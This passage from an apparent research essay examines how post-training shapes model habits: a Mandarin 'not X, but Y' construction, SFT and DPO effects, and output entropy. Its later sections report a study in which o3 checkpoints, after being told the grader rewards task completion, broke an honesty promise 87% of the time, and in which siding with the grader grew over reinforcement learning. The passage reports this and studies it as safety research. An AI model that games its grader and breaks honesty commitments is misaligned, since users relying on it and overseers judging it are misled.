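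Some habits of commercial models hardly appear in the open checkpoints. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted how often models writing in Mandarin use a construction meaning "not X, but Y", which many readers regard as a sign of machine writing. Five commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.9 times in a sample of human writing. Twelve open checkpoints of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, used it 0 to 1.4 times, and ten of them were below 0.5.

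Size is only one possible reason. The commercial models are also much newer, and their developers haven't disclosed the training data. Whatever the reason, researchers can't find out which training stage creates a strong habit by studying models that don't have it.

Peng and colleagues found that the construction became slightly more common from base to SFT in all five open families, and from SFT to DPO in both families with a DPO checkpoint. But these increases are fragile. For OLMo 2, excluding unfinished answers turns the increase from base to SFT into a decrease. In OLMo 2's preference data, the construction appears in 253 of about 377,000 preferred answers and 200 of the rejected ones, but this difference largely disappears after adjusting for answer length and the share of Chinese text.

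The researchers say that comparing checkpoints can't establish the cause. They propose adding or removing the construction in otherwise matched preference pairs, then repeating the training from the same SFT checkpoint with several seeds. The same design would work equally well for a stock opening in English.

Ai2's post-training data also contains many answers by other companies' models. If reinforcement learning had already made those answers less varied, SFT on them would teach Ai2's model to be less varied too. A loss of variety at Ai2's SFT stage may therefore be partly due to another company's reinforcement learning.

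The effect of fine-tuning can depend heavily on who wrote the training answers. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead used correct solutions that the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%. They report only accuracy here, but a similar experiment could measure variety after fine-tuning on answers from people, from a base model and from a model after reinforcement learning.

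### Narrow output and goals

A fall in entropy does not show that a model has stopped predicting text and started pursuing a goal. A program that prints the same sentence every time has zero entropy and no goal. Poor calibration does not show this either, since a weather forecaster can consistently overestimate the chance of rain without caring whether it rains. Varied answers and accurate probabilities also don't rule out a goal, because an agent could give both whenever that served its goal.

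Testing whether a model is pursuing a goal requires changing what it believes would achieve that goal and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* for one possible goal, the approval of the program or model that grades its answers. A model that seeks a high grade and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so tests of ordinary outputs, including calibration and entropy, cannot tell them apart.

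The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other, these preferences are swapped. They taught the models these beliefs through training because a capable model might disbelieve such a claim in its prompt, or recognise it as a test.

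The honesty comparison used two checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Each was given a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while their choices between users and developers changed comparatively little.

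This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, which Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open in their definition. It also doesn't rule out Hubinger and colleagues' conditioning hypothesis, because a predictor that had come to expect an assistant who tries to please graders would also write different text after learning what the graders want. A broken promise affects someone relying on the model in the same way whichever explanation is right.

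Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on o3, because OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoints. They could try it on the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 Think, and measure entropy and calibration on the same models. A small model may not have learned enough about graders for the documents to change its behaviour, so a null result would be hard to interpret. If the rate of siding with the grader rose at one stage and entropy fell at another, that would be direct evidence that the two changes are separate.
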